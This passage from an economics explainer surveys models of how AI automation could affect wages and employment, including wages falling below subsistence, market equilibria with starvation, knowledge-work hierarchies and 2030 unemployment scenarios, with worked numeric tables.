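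He does not expect this to last, because technology must eventually reach physical limits. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, additional AI and capital will compete for the same land and energy, and wages will fall as they did when populations grew before the Industrial Revolution. With full automation, starvation would no longer keep wages from falling below what a person needs to live. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AI system that does the same work, which may need less energy than a person.

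Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. These are guesses rather than results of the formula. They allow for laws that protect workers, customers who prefer to deal with people, and reluctance to let AI make important decisions.

The formula implies that wages would fall slowly if land's share of income stayed at 5%. Capital and the effective workforce would both have to grow a millionfold to halve the wage. Wages would fall much faster if land became a bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek note that a fixed resource's share of income approaches 100% as machines multiply if other inputs cannot easily replace it.

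They are also less confident than Barnett that innovation would protect wages in the meantime. Suppose machines are perfect substitutes for people and land is fixed. When technology improves, machines earn more, so owners build more of them until the return falls back to what savers require. A worker adds as much output as some fixed number of machines, so the wage falls back too. Innovation would help workers for longer if it made them more productive relative to machines.

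In a discussion below Trammell's essay, Barnett wrote that they had identified almost the same conditions for falling wages. Trammell agreed, but declined to say how likely those conditions were. He added that he might be more pessimistic than Barnett, because capital could also move away from uses that help workers.

### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the period before machines can do everything. In their model, output requires many tasks, which are gross complements, and machines become able to do simpler tasks first. Once a task is automated, a unit of capital does as much of it as a unit of labour.

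In one example, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2. The table shows how the wage changes as machines become able to do more tasks while the amount of capital stays the same.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
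| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

At first, automation lets people concentrate on the tasks that only they can do, which limit production, and the wage rises almost sevenfold. But as machines spread across more tasks and people crowd into fewer, the work that only people can do stops being scarce. By the time machines can do 91% of the tasks, the wage has lost 85% of its peak value, even though machines still can't do the other 9%. After that, some people work alongside machines on automated tasks, where a unit of labour is worth as much as a unit of capital.

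More capital postpones the collapse in wages, because the remaining human tasks stay scarce for longer. With 100 units of capital for each unit of labour, that scarcity would end when machines could do 99% of the tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
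| Business as usual | Machines learn 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise along with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline | Machines learn every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive | Machines learn every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines learn many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

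The 20-year and 5-year periods come from a 2023 forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In these two scenarios, the wage starts at about 1.4 and ends at 0.5, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. In the last scenario, wages recover because owners accumulate enough capital to make the remaining human tasks scarce again.

If some tasks always remain, faster automation is good for workers up to a point. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, long-run wage growth is highest when automation takes over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18% a year, capital cannot accumulate fast enough and wages collapse.

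A government could try to protect wages by slowing automation. In the baseline scenario, Korinek and Suh find that limits starting around year 14 would keep wages growing, but that the economy would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had. It would then be cheaper to let machines do the work and give workers a small part of the additional output, provided governments actually shared it.

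Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour loses its scarcity after 25. The resource makes it unprofitable to keep accumulating capital, so automation always outpaces capital accumulation eventually. When machines also automate research, wages can collapse and then rise rapidly, because better technology makes a unit of labour more productive even if it is worth no more than a unit of capital. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely to matter, but they do not combine them in one model.

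### Where the wage would end up

Trammell calls Korinek and Suh's calculation of the final wage "misguided". He accepts that wages could stop growing, but he doesn't think economic data can show whether they would end up low.

To see why, suppose that today's economy fits the formula

Y = 1 / (1/(AK) + 1/(BL))

which has an elasticity of 0.5. We could just as well assume that workers are twice as productive as this and give the labour term twice the weight. That term would then be 2/(2BL), which equals 1/(BL), so the two versions match today's data equally well. But if machines became perfect substitutes, the original formula would turn into AK + BL, with a wage of B, while the other would turn into AK + 2 × 2BL, with a wage of 4B. A final wage of 0.5 could therefore just as easily be 2, which is more than the 1.4 that workers earn at the start of Korinek and Suh's simulations. It could also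 be 0.125.

Whether wages would fall depends on how many machines it would take to replace a person at tasks that machines cannot yet do. Korinek and Suh assume that one unit of capital always replaces one unit of labour. If some of the last tasks to be automated instead took 100 units of capital to replace one unit of labour, people could specialise in those tasks and earn far more.

Korinek has accepted the objection, and he and Trammell repeat it in their joint paper. They consider the initial rise in wages a robust result, but say the later fall depends on how the transition to full automation unfolds. But a summary of one of Korinek's lectures, *The economics of transformative AI*, says a sudden collapse in wages is likely after some threshold.

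### Could workers do better without machines?

Restrepo proves that full automation leaves total wages no lower than they were without machines, which seems to contradict the cases of falling wages. The reason for his result is that workers could always move to a zone without AI. In the economy with desk work and hands-on work, people earned $25 an hour without machines. If employers now paid only $20 an hour, a worker who moved to the zone would raise total output by $5 an hour, and competition rules out such unused gains.

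The proof requires constant returns, so that one person can produce a hundredth of what 100 people did. It also requires that the people who move need only their own labour.

Korinek and Suh's simulations meet both requirements, and their results agree with Restrepo's. In their example with ten units of capital, the wage falls 85%, from a peak of 6.8 to 1. People would also earn 1 if there were no machines at all, so workers end up no worse off than before automation began.

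Adding land changes the result. Suppose the fixed input in Trammell's economy, where Y = √(AK + BL), is land, and its owners receive the income that does not go to workers or machines.

| AK | Output | Wage | Income of machine owners | Income of landowners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 99 | 10 | 0.05 | 4.95 | 5 |

Workers could still produce as much as before if they had a zone with enough land, but they would have to pay for that land. When AK reaches 99, the land costs ten times as much as it did before there were machines, because machine owners want it too. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails in such a case. Total income from wages and land still rises from 1 to 5.05, but none of the increase goes to wages.

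In the economy where capital leaves the workers, equipment plays the same role as land. Workers earned 5 when they had all 100 units of capital, and they would earn 5 again in a zone that had those units. A commenter in the online discussion *Automation only decreases wages if the economy becomes “decreasing returns to scale”* observes that workers in this economy would be far better off if they walled themselves off. But the wall would have to keep capital in, because once robots produce 5 units of output per unit of capital, owners can earn 100 times as much outside as they did when workers used their equipment. A worker who owned all the capital would have no reason to stay in the zone, since leaving would raise their income from 10 to 500.

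Even when Restrepo's proof holds, it rules out only a fall in total wages. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, study an economy with constant returns in which some workers compete with AI, some are needed to build it, and others do work that AI neither replaces nor requires. As AI becomes more productive, its price falls, and so does the pay of the workers it can replace. The pay of those who help build AI grows faster than output, and everyone else's pay grows at the same rate as output. Total wages can therefore rise while a large group becomes poorer. Jackson and Kanik show that taxes on the winners could fund compensation for the losers, which the market would not provide by itself.

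### What one would need to measure

We cannot tell from a falling labour share which case applies, because the share falls towards zero in all of them. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns there is a labour share at which wages are highest, and that it depends only on the amount of capital per worker. As long as the labour share is above that level, more automation raises wages, and they conclude that a declining share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten units of capital, wages peaked at a labour share of about 84%. To apply such a result, we need to know the amount of capital per worker as well as the labour share.

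The share of income that goes to natural resources is a better test of Barnett's argument. According to Trammell and Korinek, it is below 5% and not noticeably rising, and people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Land and energy are therefore unlikely to cause a wage collapse in the near future. But these figures are weak evidence about the distant future, when there could be vastly more machines. If the resource share began to climb as automation advanced, Barnett's case would be much stronger.

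The answer also depends on how easily machines can replace people across the economy. Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than one, which means that capital cannot yet drive growth without more labour or better technology for workers. As the elasticity rises above one, the effect on wages will depend on whether it stops at 2 or 5, where people would still benefit from more machines, or continues towards perfect substitution.

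One could detect capital shifting away from workers by tracking equipment per worker in the jobs people still do. If it falls while investment in production without people grows, wages could fall even with cheap land and constant returns to scale. Comparing productivity growth in production with and without people would show whether better technology for workers is making up for the lost equipment.

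The hardest thing to measure is how much capital it would take to replace a person at the tasks machines cannot yet do. Today's wages and output are consistent with almost any answer. Once someone can build a robot that does the work, economists could infer the amount from its price.

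## When is there no wage at which a person would be hired?

Most of the models so far give everyone a positive wage, however low, because another hour of work always adds some output. But in the market with 100 workers, employers would not take the forty-first even for free. In proving that markets can clear, economists mostly ruled out such cases by assumption.

### What the existence theorems assume

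In the 1950s, economists proved that under certain conditions a competitive economy has prices and wages at which every market clears at once. Arrow and Debreu (1954) gave the best-known proof in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*. One of their theorems assumes that everybody starts with enough to live on and some of every good left over to sell. Arrow and Debreu called this assumption "clearly unrealistic".

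Arrow and Debreu's other theorem requires only that each person can do some kind of work that helps produce things people want. They expected this to be true of many real economies, but not where production leaves too little room to substitute one input for another. They concluded that an equilibrium can exist only if each person has an asset or a kind of labour that commands a positive price. We can't use the theorem to show that everyone's work will stay valuable, because Arrow and Debreu assumed this.

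Under one definition, a market also clears when supply exceeds demand at a price of zero, as it does for air. A labour market could then clear at a wage of zero while many people who want to work have no work.

Lionel McKenzie found a weaker condition, called irreducibility. It holds if, however the population is divided into two groups, giving one group a second copy of whatever the other owns or can do would make somebody in the receiving group better off. Hammond (1991), in *Irreducibility, Resource Relatedness and Survival in Equilibrium with Individual Non-convexities*, calls the older assumption that everyone has some of everything "extremely implausible", and argues that what matters is how far people can benefit from one another's resources. Irreducibility could fail if machines did everything and employing people cost more than it saved, because the owners of the machines would then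 gain nothing from the labour of people without property.

### An equilibrium in which some people die

*Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* (Coles and Hammond, 1993) drops the assumption that everyone can survive without trading. In its main example, farming needs land and labour in fixed proportions, so extra workers produce nothing without extra land.

Suppose 100 people live in an economy with 120 acres of farmland. Each acre takes half a year of one person's work and produces enough to keep one person alive for a year. The land could feed everyone, but it needs only 60 full-time workers. Fifty people own 2.4 acres each, and the other 50 own nothing. At any wage on which the landless can survive, all 100 people want to work, but there is work for only 60. At a lower wage, the landless starve. So no wage clears the market while everyone is alive.

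In Coles and Hammond's model, the market clears because some people starve. People who can't afford to survive sell whatever they own, eat what they can buy with the proceeds and die, which removes their labour from the market. In this case 40 of the landless die. The 50 owners and the other ten landless people do all the work the land needs, and the ten earn just enough to live on. The model doesn't determine which ten survive.

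The outcome depends on who owns the land.

| Who owns the 120 acres | Pay for a year's work (1 = just enough to live on) | Survivors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 people own 2.4 acres each, 50 own none | 1 | 60 |
| 40 own 2.6 acres each, 40 own 0.4 acres each, 20 own none | 0.75 | 60 |
| 80 own 1.5 acres each, 20 own none | 0 | 80 |
| Everyone owns 1.2 acres | 0 | 100 |

In the second case, the small farmers get a quarter of what they need from rent, so they can live on a wage of 0.75. The landless can't, and all of them die, along with half of the small farmers. In the last two cases, the owners can do more work than the land needs, so labour is worth nothing and the wage is zero, which harms nobody when everyone owns land.

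A labour-saving machine can make the landless worse off. Suppose that in the first case a free machine halves the work needed on each acre. The harvest is as large as before, but the land now needs only 30 workers, fewer than the 50 owners, so the wage falls from subsistence to zero and the last ten landless people die too.

Coles and Hammond prove that equilibria of this kind can be Pareto efficient, because saving another person would mean taking food from someone who survives. Starvation is therefore not a market failure in the usual sense. Workers can do better by setting up on their own in Restrepo's zone without AI, but the landless cannot, because they have no land to take with them.

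Dividing the land equally would keep everyone alive. So would taxing rents at 83% and sharing the proceeds equally, which would give each person just enough to live on. Unlike Wicksell's wage supplement, this payment doesn't depend on having a job. Food subsidies would not help in this example, because taxes on rents and wages would have to fund them, and prices would adjust until everyone could buy exactly as much food as before. This result for subsidies depends on the fixed proportions of land and labour. Coles and Hammond doubt that private charity would be enough, because each donor can leave the giving to others.

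The model does not include time, whereas real famines unfold over months and often kill through disease. Its best use is to correct the belief that a competitive market must keep people alive if there is enough food.

### When a free worker costs too much

A surplus farm worker adds nothing, but in other jobs an extra person can reduce profits. Suppose software does an hour's work for $2. A person could do the same work, but would need $8 worth of supervision, checking and insurance. Even if this person worked for free, the employer would lose $6 an hour by not using the software. The most an employer will pay someone is

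cost of having software do the work − cost of supervising, checking and insuring the person

which here is $2 − $8 = −$6. Zhu's compute-cost ceiling leaves out the second term. Even the highest ceiling worked out from Zhu's formula earlier, $7.06 an hour, would not cover an overhead of $8.

Software needs checking too. If checking its work costs $5 an hour, using software costs $7 an hour in total, and an unpaid worker loses the employer only $1 an hour. The result depends on how much more supervision a person needs than the software does.

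Someone who is too expensive to employ in one job may still be worth employing in another, so overhead shuts people out of work only if it exceeds the value of their work in every job they can do. In the earlier economy with desk work and hands-on work, an hour of hands-on work was worth $44 even after machines could do it. With overhead of $8 an hour, a worker could still earn $36.

Subsidies are a poor remedy for a negative net product. The government would have to contribute $18 an hour to get an employer to pay $12 to someone whose work loses the firm $6 before wages. Giving the person $12 directly would cost a third less. The subsidy makes sense only if having the job is worth at least $6 an hour beyond the pay, for instance because the person learns something.

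### Do people make AI's work better or worse?

A person who improves the result can be worth employing even if software is cheap. If someone catches errors that would have cost the employer $15 but needs $8 of supervision, the employer would pay them up to $7 on top of paying for the software.

There is some evidence from medicine that people improve on what AI does alone. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) cites a meta-analysis by Krakowski and colleagues in which people and AI together diagnosed skin cancer more accurately than either did alone. But AI has improved a lot since then, and the gain in accuracy may not have been worth the doctor's pay.

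People are also slow. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in 2024 that AI models work 10 to 100 times as fast as people (cited in Ide and Talamàs, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*). If software can read 100 scans an hour but a doctor takes five minutes to review each one, only 12 get finished an hour. A hospital may accept the slowdown to avoid missing a cancer, but a firm that sorts invoices probably would not. A person in the middle of a process can also add work for others, as in the three-step job where someone then had to check the AI's output twice.

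Radiologists are a well-known example of people who have kept their jobs. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists, and by 2017 AI models were beating radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) reports that demand for radiologists and their pay are at record highs. It says hospitals still need them because real cases vary more than test cases and because someone has to be liable for mistakes. If cases vary, a radiologist may improve the diagnosis, whereas liability could keep a radiologist in work even if the AI never needed correcting, but only until the rules change.

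In *The Turing Valley*, the value of a person's help depends on what the AI is bad at. Success in a job takes two kinds of knowledge, such as diagnosing an illness and communicating with the patient. When a person and an AI work together, they can rely on whichever is better at each.

Suppose a person can handle 50% of diagnoses and 80% of conversations, while an AI can handle 90% of diagnoses but 30% of conversations. If the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, the person succeeds with 40% of patients, the AI with 27%, and the two together with 72%. The table shows the effect of improving the AI when there is plenty of compute and each request for help takes half as long as a job. A person with an income of 1 earns the value of one successfully treated patient in the time a job takes.

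| AI's diagnoses | AI's conversations | AI alone succeeds | AI and person together succeed | Person's income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 30% | 27% | 72% | 1.23 |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 80% | 1.43 |
| 90% | 60% | 54% | 72% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 80% | 72% | 72% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 0.63 |

The person's income rises when the AI gets better at diagnosis, where it already beats them, but falls when it gets better at conversation, where it is behind, because the person's help is needed less. Once the AI is better at both, further progress raises the person's income again because the AI can help them more. Ide and Talamàs therefore predict that if AI starts out worse than people at everything and improves gradually, total labour income will fall before it rises.

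In the last two rows, the person adds nothing to what the AI can do alone, but still has an income because there are more patients than the AI and the person can treat between them.

### When AI can work alone

In their 2025 paper, Ide and Talamàs also ask what happens when the work runs out. They treat office work as a series of problems of varying difficulty. Someone with a knowledge level of 0.5 can solve half of them. Anyone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable colleague, but each question takes some of the colleague's time. Firms therefore give routine problems to less knowledgeable people and save the experts for the hard ones.

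A unit of compute does the same work as one person with the AI's level of knowledge. Autonomous AI can do jobs by itself as well as answer questions. Non-autonomous AI can only answer questions, like a coding assistant that makes suggestions to a programmer.

Suppose people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the AI's level is 0.85, and a question takes half as long as a job. The table gives wages in completed jobs.

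| | Person who can solve nothing alone | Person who can solve half | Person who can solve everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.36 | 0.62 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous AI, more jobs than people and compute can do | 0.43 | 0.64 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous AI, more compute than jobs | no work | no work | 2.00 |
| Non-autonomous AI, plenty of compute | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.24 |

When there are more jobs than people and AI can do, everyone has work. A unit of compute can complete 0.85 jobs by itself, so it rents for 0.85. Someone who can solve nothing alone can complete 85% of jobs by asking the AI each time. This help uses half a unit of compute, and after paying for it the person keeps about 0.43. People whose knowledge is close to the AI's lose the most. A person whose knowledge is exactly 0.85 earned 1.00 before and now earns 0.85.

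If there is more compute than work, some of it stands idle, its rent falls to zero, and jobs become the scarce resource. An employer can get 0.85 from each job by giving it to free AI, so the right to do a job costs 0.85. A person who can solve only half the problems would produce 0.5 per job, and the employer would lose 0.35 even at a wage of zero. If the person used the AI's free help, the employer would lose nothing but gain nothing. Everyone who knows less than the AI is therefore unemployed. Experts still earn 2.00, because an AI gets stuck on 15% of its jobs and one expert can solve the problems that about 13 AI workers leave unsolved.

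If AI cannot work alone, every job needs a person, so idle compute does not put anyone out of work. With free help from AI, anyone can complete 85% of jobs, so most people earn the same. Experts are worse off because few people need their help. Ide and Talamàs find that total output is lower than with autonomous AI, so a government that banned AI from working alone would make earnings more equal but reduce output.

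This differs from Restrepo's model, in which an hour of work always keeps some value because it saves compute. Saving compute would be worth nothing if compute were free, but rental prices for H100 chips show that it is currently far from free.

### Can the economy run out of jobs for AI?

Garicano builds on these results but doubts that the number of jobs is fixed. Entrepreneurs can create more of them by turning a vague need into a task that an AI can attempt. He calls the expense a "packaging cost", which includes specifying the job, finding the right data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for.

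If the packaging cost is lower than the AI's output in a new job, entrepreneurs keep creating jobs until they have used up all the compute. The rent of compute is then the AI's output minus the packaging cost, or 0.25 if output is 0.85 and packaging costs 0.60. Compute is valuable again, so the time of people whose work saves compute is valuable too, and nobody has to be unemployed. If packaging costs 0.85 or more, no one creates new jobs, and people who know less than the AI stay out of work.

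Garicano concludes that people would become unemployable, as horses did, only if AI worked alone, there was more compute than jobs, and new jobs were expensive to create. His argument is a good reason to doubt that cheap AI must lead to mass unemployment, but it gives less reason to expect wages to hold up. With a packaging cost of 0.60, someone who can solve nothing alone would earn only about 0.13, compared with 0.36 before AI. If packaging cost only 0.05, the wage would be 0.40.

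Garicano recommends making it cheaper to create jobs through better access to data, verification, liability rules and payment systems. But some of these changes could remove the need for a person. If new liability rules let AI sign off on scans alone, hospitals would order more scans but would no longer need a radiologist for each one. In the table, moving from non-autonomous to autonomous AI halves the pay of the least knowledgeable people even when there are plenty of jobs.

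### Wages too low for a person to work

Some people have no job even though their work is worth something. For example, a legal minimum wage of $12 an hour stops employers from hiring someone who would add $9 an hour after all overheads. Lowering the minimum to $9 or paying a subsidy of $3 an hour would get this person hired. A lower minimum would not help someone whose work loses the employer $6 an hour after overheads, because hiring them would lose money even at a wage of zero.

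A wage can also be too low for the person to do the job. Dasgupta and Ray (1987), in *Inequality as a Determinant of Malnutrition and Unemployment*, study economies in which badly fed people become more productive when they eat more. Employers then care about what they pay for each unit of work, which a lower wage can raise.

Suppose a person who eats $8 worth of food a day can do two units of work, one who eats $12 worth can do six, and one who eats $16 worth can do seven. If workers have no other income, an employer pays $4 a unit at a daily wage of $8, $2 at $12 and about $2.30 at $16, so the best wage for the employer is $12. An unemployed person may offer to work for $8, but the employer will refuse, because a worker living on $8 costs twice as much per unit as one living on $12. If a machine does a unit of work for $1.50, employers won't hire people who live on their pay alone at any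 wage.

Now suppose a person gets $4 a day from a small plot of land. With a wage of $8, this person can eat $12 worth of food and do six units of work, so each unit costs the employer $1.33, which is cheaper than the machine. People with a little property can therefore get jobs that people without any cannot. For the same reason, Dasgupta and Ray find that some transfers of assets or food to poorer people raise total output and reduce involuntary unemployment. This works only if the economy is neither very rich nor very poor. In rich countries, where most people can afford enough calories, this effect probably matters much less.

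### People who can afford not to work

For people who are already well fed, however, outside income usually raises their reservation wage, so they may turn down jobs that they would once have taken. Chandar's prediction that fewer people will work in the long run is based on this effect.

Higher wages make an extra hour of work more rewarding (the substitution effect), but they also make people rich enough to take more time off (the income effect). The income effect has been somewhat stronger in the past. According to Chandar, people in Western countries worked around 40% more in the mid-19th century than they do today.

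But as higher wages have made people richer, they have so far mostly reduced their hours rather than given up work. The share of Americans of prime working age who have a job or are looking for one has changed little in 25 years. For decades, about 90% of households with children have had at least one working adult.

Chandar expects AI to be different because more income will come from capital or the government, and such income has an income effect but no substitution effect. Chandar allows that people may keep working if they enjoy it, if they still want more goods, or if AI does not make the economy rich enough for them to stop.

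The prediction also depends on who gets the capital income. A reader of Chandar's essay pointed out that if investors expect AI to be profitable, share prices rise in advance and the gains go to people who already own shares. People who have only their wages to invest would then buy at the higher price. The reader concluded that governments would have to own some of the capital.

Whether a person works depends on the most an employer would pay them and the least they would accept, leaving aside the time it takes to find a job.

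| Most an employer would pay per hour | Least the person would accept per hour | Why the person has no job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | $30, because of a large dividend | They prefer not to work |
| $9 | $5, but the legal minimum is $12 | The law rules out the wage |
| −$6 | $5 | Employing them would lose money |
| −$6 | $30, because of a large dividend | They do not want a job and could not get one |

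All four people count as not working in employment statistics, and surveys of who wants a job would not distinguish the first person from the last. But if the dividend stopped, the first person could go back to work for $20 an hour, while the last would have no income.

Whether there is a wage at which a person would be hired also depends on how governments pay people. Chandar imagines a payment of a million dollars a year to anyone who works 40 hours a week. This would keep a lot of people in work and even create jobs for people with a negative net product. Someone whose work loses an employer $6 an hour could pay the employer about $12,000 a year to hire them and still be far better off. The labour market would then clear at a wage below zero. If the payment were only $10,000, it wouldn't cover the employer's loss, so the same person would get neither the job nor the payment.

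## What happens to jobs when wages and workers adjust slowly?

Even where a market-clearing wage exists that people would accept, the market may take a long time to reach it, because pay falls slowly, finding a job takes time, and people may lack the skills for the jobs that are growing. Economists usually treat the resulting unemployment as temporary. But if AI keeps taking over tasks, people may lose jobs faster than others find them.

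### How quickly does pay fall?

In 2025, American universities cut back on hiring economists. James K. Galbraith's *Labor Day 2025* (Institute for New Economic Thinking, 2025) reports that Lawrence Katz, a prominent labour economist at Harvard, could place only three of his seven new PhDs in tenure-track jobs. Starting salaries were about $150,000, and neither the departments nor the graduates proposed less. Galbraith says almost all regular employers cut hiring instead of pay when money is short.

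Galbraith concludes that the standard theory of labour markets is wrong, but one bad year in one profession cannot show that, and the theory allows for pay that falls slowly. Graduates who give up on university jobs and take worse-paid work elsewhere are also accepting a pay cut, as he acknowledges.

The wider evidence on how quickly wages adjust is mixed. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that employers reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it for people who stay. But new hires' pay follows productivity closely, and laid-off workers who find new jobs earn 10 to 20% less than before. Pay cuts also became common in the downturns of 2009 and 2020, and between 2021 and 2023 real wages fell by several percent because prices rose faster than pay.

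Korinek and colleagues assume that pay closes half of the gap to the market-clearing wage each year, and also test a tenth. The difference between the two speeds is large in the market with 100 workers. Suppose demand falls from L = 200 − 4w to L = 140 − 4w, and everyone would accept the new clearing wage of $10.

| Years after the fall in demand | Wage if half the gap closes each year | People employed | Wage if a tenth closes each year | People employed |
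| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $25.00 | 40 | $25.00 | 40 |
| 1 | $17.50 | 70 | $23.50 | 46 |
| 2 | $13.75 | 85 | $22.15 | 51 |
| 5 | $10.47 | 98 | $18.86 | 65 |

Demand falls only once in this example. If AI improved every year, the clearing wage would keep falling and pay would keep lagging behind it.

### Why employers post vacancies

Finding work would take time even if wages could fall overnight. Economists describe this with search-and-matching models, in which employers pay to advertise vacancies and unemployed people search for those vacancies.

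A job has to be worth more than the worker's alternative, the same one that sets the reservation wage. Otherwise any wage that attracts a worker is more than the job brings in, and no employer will advertise it. The difference between the two is the surplus, which the employer and worker share. The employer's part has to cover the cost of advertising, including the months when nobody suitable applies. Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, use the standard condition, which amounts to

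c = f × θ × S

where c is the monthly cost of a vacancy, f is the chance of filling it that month, θ is the employer's share of the surplus and S is the surplus. If the right-hand side is larger, more employers advertise, and competition for applicants lowers f until the two sides are equal.

Suppose a job brings in $100,000 over its lifetime, and the worker's alternative is worth $76,000. The employer gets half of the $24,000 surplus, or $12,000. If a vacancy costs $3,000 a month, employers post vacancies until the chance of filling one in a given month falls to 25%. The table shows what happens as software reduces what the job brings in. It assumes that 2% of employed people leave or lose their jobs each month, and that a jobseeker's monthly chance of finding work halves when an employer's chance of filling a vacancy doubles.

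| Value of the job | Surplus | Employer's chance of filling a vacancy each month | Jobseeker's chance of finding a job each month | Unemployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | $24,000 | 25% | 40% | 4.8% |
| $88,000 | $12,000 | 50% | 20% | 9.1% |
| $82,000 | $6,000 | 100% | 10% | 16.7% |
| $76,000 | $0 | no vacancies | 0% | rises until nobody has a job |

A 12% fall in the value of the job almost doubles unemployment, because it halves the surplus. The table overstates the effect because it holds the worker's alternative fixed at $76,000. When jobs become harder to find, reservation wages fall, which restores part of the surplus.

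### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues model the American economy up to 2030, including both slow pay cuts and slow job searches. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the model in September 2026. They present three scenarios without assigning probabilities to them.

They divide workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62% of workers, and AI affects tasks only in these occupations. Other occupations, such as construction and repair, change only because people move into them and because the economy grows. Tasks are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, as in the earlier example with desk work and hands-on work.

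| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks AI can affect, as a share of all work | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain when AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

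They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. The extreme scenario therefore requires that share to grow twentyfold in three and a half years.

The rise in overall productivity is roughly the share of work done with AI, times the log productivity gain on that work, times labour's 60% share of income. In the substantial scenario, this is 0.12 × 0.45 × 0.6, or about 3%. Output rises by more because companies also add equipment.

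Each month, the model calculates the wage at which employers would keep everyone in the cognitive group. Actual pay moves only part of the way toward that wage, so employers want fewer people than they have. They stop replacing people who quit, and if that is not enough, they lay others off.

The unemployed look for work in both groups, but a software engineer needs time to become an electrician. In normal times, a month of searching in the other group is only 17% as effective as a month of searching in one's own. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, since many people would be trying to switch at once. They acknowledge that nobody can estimate these figures precisely, because AI has not yet displaced many workers.

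| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
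| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The model implies that even in the extreme scenario, if people could change occupations instantly, everyone would earn about 7% more than without AI and unemployment would stay at its normal level. About 23% of cognitive workers would have to move to other jobs. Cognitive workers instead end up with lower pay and 18% unemployment because they cannot move fast enough.

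The 7% depends on how quickly companies can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% increase in what capital earns. If it grew by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario would end up 9% below its no-AI path instead of 10% above it.

Total pay in the extreme scenario is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and the owners of capital receive nearly all of the extra output. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level, and everyone else would still be more than 20% better off. Korinek and colleagues note that no government has made transfers on this scale in response to new technology.

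The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. The 34% rise in other wages depends on this omission, since capable robots would compete for the same physical jobs. The model also assumes that workers who switch occupations immediately earn the full wage of the new one, despite the evidence that displaced workers take pay cuts.

### Lower pay or fewer jobs

Korinek and colleagues rerun the extreme scenario with different speeds of adjustment for cognitive pay.

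| Part of the gap that pay closes in a year | Cognitive wages | Other wages | Unemployment among cognitive workers | Unemployment among all workers | GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it, immediately | −42.2% | +70.1% | 2.6% | 3.1% | +36.6% |
| Half | −11.5% | +33.6% | 17.9% | 11.9% | +32.4% |
| A quarter | −2.9% | +25.8% | 21.7% | 13.9% | +30.5% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | +21.1% | 24.0% | 15.2% | +29.2% |

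Flexible pay prevents unemployment, but it falls far short of the outcome in which everyone earns 7% more. It keeps people in cognitive jobs, where employment falls by only 1.3%, when nearly a quarter of those workers are needed elsewhere. This happens partly because people in the model can change groups only by becoming unemployed first, and whether they quit depends on how easy it is to find a job, not on how much better other jobs pay. In reality, a manager whose pay had dropped by 42% while electricians' pay rose by 70% would have a strong reason to retrain, so the actual fall in pay would probably be smaller.

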